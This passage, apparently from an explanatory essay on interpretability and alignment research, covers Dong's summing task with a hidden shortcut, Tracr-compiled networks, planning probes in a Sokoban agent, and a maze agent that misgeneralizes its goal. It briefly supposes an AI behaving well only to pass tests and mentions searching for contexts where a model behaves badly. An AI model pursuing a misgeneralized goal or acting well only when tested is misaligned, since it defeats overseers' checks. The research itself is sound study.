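*s*(*t*) = 2*s*(*t*−1) − *s*(*t*−4).

So a network can double the previous number and subtract the one four places back. In the example, 2 × 16 − 5 = 27. This shortcut fails when the previous number is not itself a sum. Here are both rules' answers for a few inputs:

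| Last four numbers | Is the last one a sum? | Intended rule | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 9, 2, 16 | yes | 27 | 27 |
| 9, 2, 16, 27 | yes | 45 | 45 |
| 5, 9, 2, 40 | no | 51 | 11 |
| 9, 2, 16, 3 | no | 21 | 61 |
| 20, 7, 30, 12 | no | 49 | 4 |

The two answers differ by the gap between the last number and the sum of the three before it. Almost any random last number will therefore distinguish them, even in an input no longer than those in training.

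A single accuracy score would not be enough to interpret the result. The experimenter needs accuracy on inputs where the rules agree, accuracy on inputs where they differ, and the share of the latter on which the network gives the shortcut's answer. These are the scores, in percent, that different kinds of network should get, if a slip produces one of the 63 wrong numbers at random:

| What the network does | Correct, rules agree | Correct, rules differ | Shortcut's answer, rules differ |
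|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the three numbers | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Adds them, with a slip one time in five | 80 | 80 | 0.3 |
| Uses the shortcut | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Uses the shortcut, with a slip one time in five | 80 | 0.3 | 80 |
| Guesses wherever the rules differ | 100 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The last row, a capability failure, looks almost the same as the shortcut in the first two columns, and only the third column separates them. A modest sample of 256 distinguishing inputs is enough to do this, since a network that guesses would give the shortcut's answer about 4 times, and one that uses the shortcut but makes some errors would give it about 205 times.

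Dong compared accuracy on inputs where the two rules differ with accuracy on inputs where they agree. With *K* = 2, the ratio of the first to the second was 0.94, so the networks had learned the true sum. With *K* = 3 and *K* = 4, the ratios were 0.11 and 0.03. Accuracy where the rules differ was 6.0% and 1.5%, and guessing gives 1.6%. These networks were not adding the numbers, but the two accuracies alone do not show that they were using the shortcut instead of guessing.

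Training times are further evidence that the networks learned the shortcut. For *K* from 2 to 6, they needed 300, 1,738, 1,175, 938 and 962 steps. The true sum uses more numbers as *K* grows, while the shortcut always uses two, so a network that learns the shortcut should not need longer for larger *K*. The change came at *K* = 3 because with *K* = 2 the true sum also uses only two numbers, so the shortcut saves nothing. Dong estimates that the true sum with *K* = 6 would have taken about 300,000 steps, but this is only a rough guide because it appears to extrapolate from the slowdown between *K* = 2 and *K* = 3, where the networks had learned different rules.

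Each position had a fixed chance of being a sum. Unless that chance was 100%, some training positions contradicted the shortcut, and the true sum fit the data better. Dong concludes that training arrives at the solution that is easier to find, even if another is more accurate.

### Finding the rivals

Dong designed the task to measure how training time grows with the number of parts a solution needs, and did not intend it to allow a shortcut. Dong then noticed that networks learned *K* = 4 faster than *K* = 3. The first explanation was that networks learned partial sums before the full one, but none of eight runs showed any sign of this. A later test on distinguishing inputs revealed the shortcut, and Dong withdrew the results for *K* = 3 and above as measurements of the intended solution.

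The ordinary test could not have revealed the shortcut, because every position in its sequences was a sum and the shortcut is always right on such sequences, however long they are. Testing longer sequences of the same kind would therefore not have helped. An experimenter who rules out one alternative to the intended algorithm may still miss another.

One systematic way to search for rival rules is to hide part of the input and train a second network on the rest. If a network that sees only the previous number and the one four places back does much better than chance, there must be a rule that uses just those two numbers. An unexpected result, such as a harder version of the task taking less time to learn, is another reason to look for rivals.

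The best protection against shortcuts is a proof. The summing task had a shortcut because earlier answers became part of later inputs. In Dong's second task, the network reads random bits and, at certain points, must give the parity of the bits at *K* particular places in a short window. These points are far enough apart that no earlier answer falls inside a later window. Dong proves that a predictor that ignores even one of the *K* bits can do no better than chance.

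The proof rules out shortcuts that read fewer bits, but it doesn't show how a network combines the bits it reads. No behavioral test could show that here, because *K* = 5 allows only 32 combinations, and a network that gets all of them right gives the same answers whether it flips a bit or looks up a count. The task is therefore good for measuring training time but useless for studying which of two rules a network tends to learn. To study that, an experimenter would want a task with exactly one rival rule, known in advance.

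### Networks compiled from known programs

Even on a well-designed task, experimenters have to infer what a trained network computes. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner, Kramár and colleagues published in 2023, removes that uncertainty by translating a program written in RASP directly into the weights of a transformer that runs it, without training. Researchers can then apply an interpretability method to the network and compare its findings with the program. For example, a method that decompiles networks into RASP should recover a program equivalent to the original.

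If a method gets a compiled network wrong, we have little reason to trust it on a trained one. Success on a compiled network is weaker evidence, because the compiler gives each variable its own place in the network's activations, while trained networks often store several variables in overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues also compressed compiled networks so that variables had to share space, which makes the networks more realistic but no longer guarantees that they follow the program exactly.

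A compiled network is also never trained, so it can show whether a method recognizes a given shortcut in the weights, but not how often training produces that shortcut. A fair test would include compiled networks for both the intended rule and the shortcut, since a method that always reports the intended rule would otherwise look perfect.

### Agents inspected for planning

A rule for predicting the next number in a sequence is far from an objective. Puzzles and mazes are better tests of learned objectives because an agent can reach the same goal by different routes, and ordinary search programs can compute the right answer for comparison.

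In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on the game by reinforcement learning, without building in search or a model of the game. Giving the network extra computation steps before its first move raised its success rate. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) studied a network of this design with 1.29 million weights and found that it often made redundant moves at the start of a level, but fewer when given extra computation steps. They suggest that it had learned to make these moves to gain time to compute.

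That behavior suggests planning but does not establish it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in the agent's activations. They trained simple classifiers to predict, for each square of the level, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The classifiers could recover planned routes before the agent had taken them. They then added the corresponding signals to the activations and could make the agent follow a different route, so the agent was using this information to choose its moves.

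This is good evidence of planning, but a plan is not the same as an objective. In ordinary Sokoban, training rewards only getting the boxes onto the marked squares, and these experiments don't test that goal against an alternative. An experimenter could introduce one, pushing boxes to the wall, by training only on levels whose marked squares lie along a wall. The experimenter could then move the squares to the middle and use the classifiers to see whether the agent plans routes to the squares or to the wall. Because the classifiers would show the plan even in levels where the agent failed to carry it out, this would help distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill.

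In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined an agent from the original experiments on goal misgeneralization. It had trained with the cheese always near the top right corner, so it could have learned to go to the corner rather than the cheese. They found eleven channels in the network that tracked the position of the cheese, and could partly steer the agent to other places by changing them. But depending on the maze, the agent sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese. Someone who had found only the eleven channels might have concluded that the agent had learned the intended goal. Researchers who find a representation of the intended goal therefore also need to know when it controls the agent's actions.

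### How much toy tasks can tell us about alignment

Researchers disagree about whether such work helps align advanced systems. Skeptics point out that a network that sorts numbers doesn't understand what alignment is or what its designers want, so it can neither share their aims nor pretend to. In their view, if a training method makes such a network follow the intended rule, that is very weak evidence that the method would work on a system that does understand these things. Some skeptics add that small networks trained on clean tasks are much easier to interpret than even a one-layer language model, so progress on them can give a false impression of how close researchers are to understanding real systems.

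One reply to this objection is that a toy task only has to share the feature that produces the effect under study, and researchers can then check the explanation on larger models. For example, the circles found in small modular-addition networks have counterparts in pretrained language models. Exact tasks also let researchers try many ideas quickly and with little compute before turning to large models, but this doesn't answer the objection, because evidence that is easy to get can still be irrelevant.

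Dong's paper contains evidence for both sides because it studies both small networks and language models. The evidence for the skeptics is that the numbers from the small networks did not carry over to the language models. In the bit task, each additional missing part of a solution multiplied training time by at least 11. In Pythia language models, the factor was between about 1.3 and 2.7, depending on how Dong measured it. Dong's explanation is that language models build most of a mechanism in stages that are useful on their own, whereas the bit task gives no credit for partial progress. The lack of partial credit kept the task free of shortcuts, but it also made the task unlike natural text.

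Some qualitative results did carry over. Dong found that Pythia models trained too long on ordinary text could no longer learn induction, the copying mechanism described earlier, from data full of repeated passages. A simplified mathematical model and experiments on small networks had suggested that the damage was in the weights that determine where attention goes, not in those that determine what it passes on. In the Pythia models, resetting the first group of weights restored the ability to learn induction in six of six cases. Resetting the second group restored it in none of six, the same as no reset.

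Toy experiments can also show which feature of a real system matters. In the Pythia models, induction did not develop within the training budget if repeated passages made up too small a share of the data. To find out why, Dong diluted a small task with three kinds of filler. Random symbols produced no such threshold, nor did a single copying task, which the network mastered quickly, but a family of 24 copying tasks did. Dong concludes that the threshold appears only when the network always has something else left to learn, as it does with natural text. A researcher who had used only random filler would have wrongly concluded that small networks don't show the effect.

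None of these results concerns goals, so they do not rebut the objection in its original form. The objection defeats any argument that a method will align advanced systems because it worked on parity or sorting, and any attempt to estimate how common goal misgeneralization will be from its frequency in small networks. It also means that some failures can't be studied in these networks at all. For example, a network that adds numbers has no representation of being trained or tested, so it can't behave well in order to pass.

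Algorithmic tasks still have other uses. One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and the summing task is a counterexample to the claim that a perfect score on new data shows that a network learned the intended rule. Exact tasks can also reveal bad methods. If a technique for reading objectives from weights can't distinguish the true sum from the shortcut, its results on a language model deserve little confidence. This applies only to techniques that should work on any network. Asking a model to describe its aims fails on a network that outputs single numbers, but that failure isn't evidence of how well the technique works on a model that can answer.

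An experimenter can also keep the exact task but use a pretrained language model, which can understand instructions and has some notion of what its users want. The experimenter can still give it a randomly generated rule with a planted rival and know the right answer to every question. AISI suggests the related problem of finding the contexts in which a model would behave badly, and asks whether a setting with a small circuit on top of simpler heuristics would make this problem tractable. If the experimenter has planted such a context, anyone can check whether a search finds it. Using a pretrained model answers part of the objection, but it brings back the uncertainty about what the model learned before the experiment.
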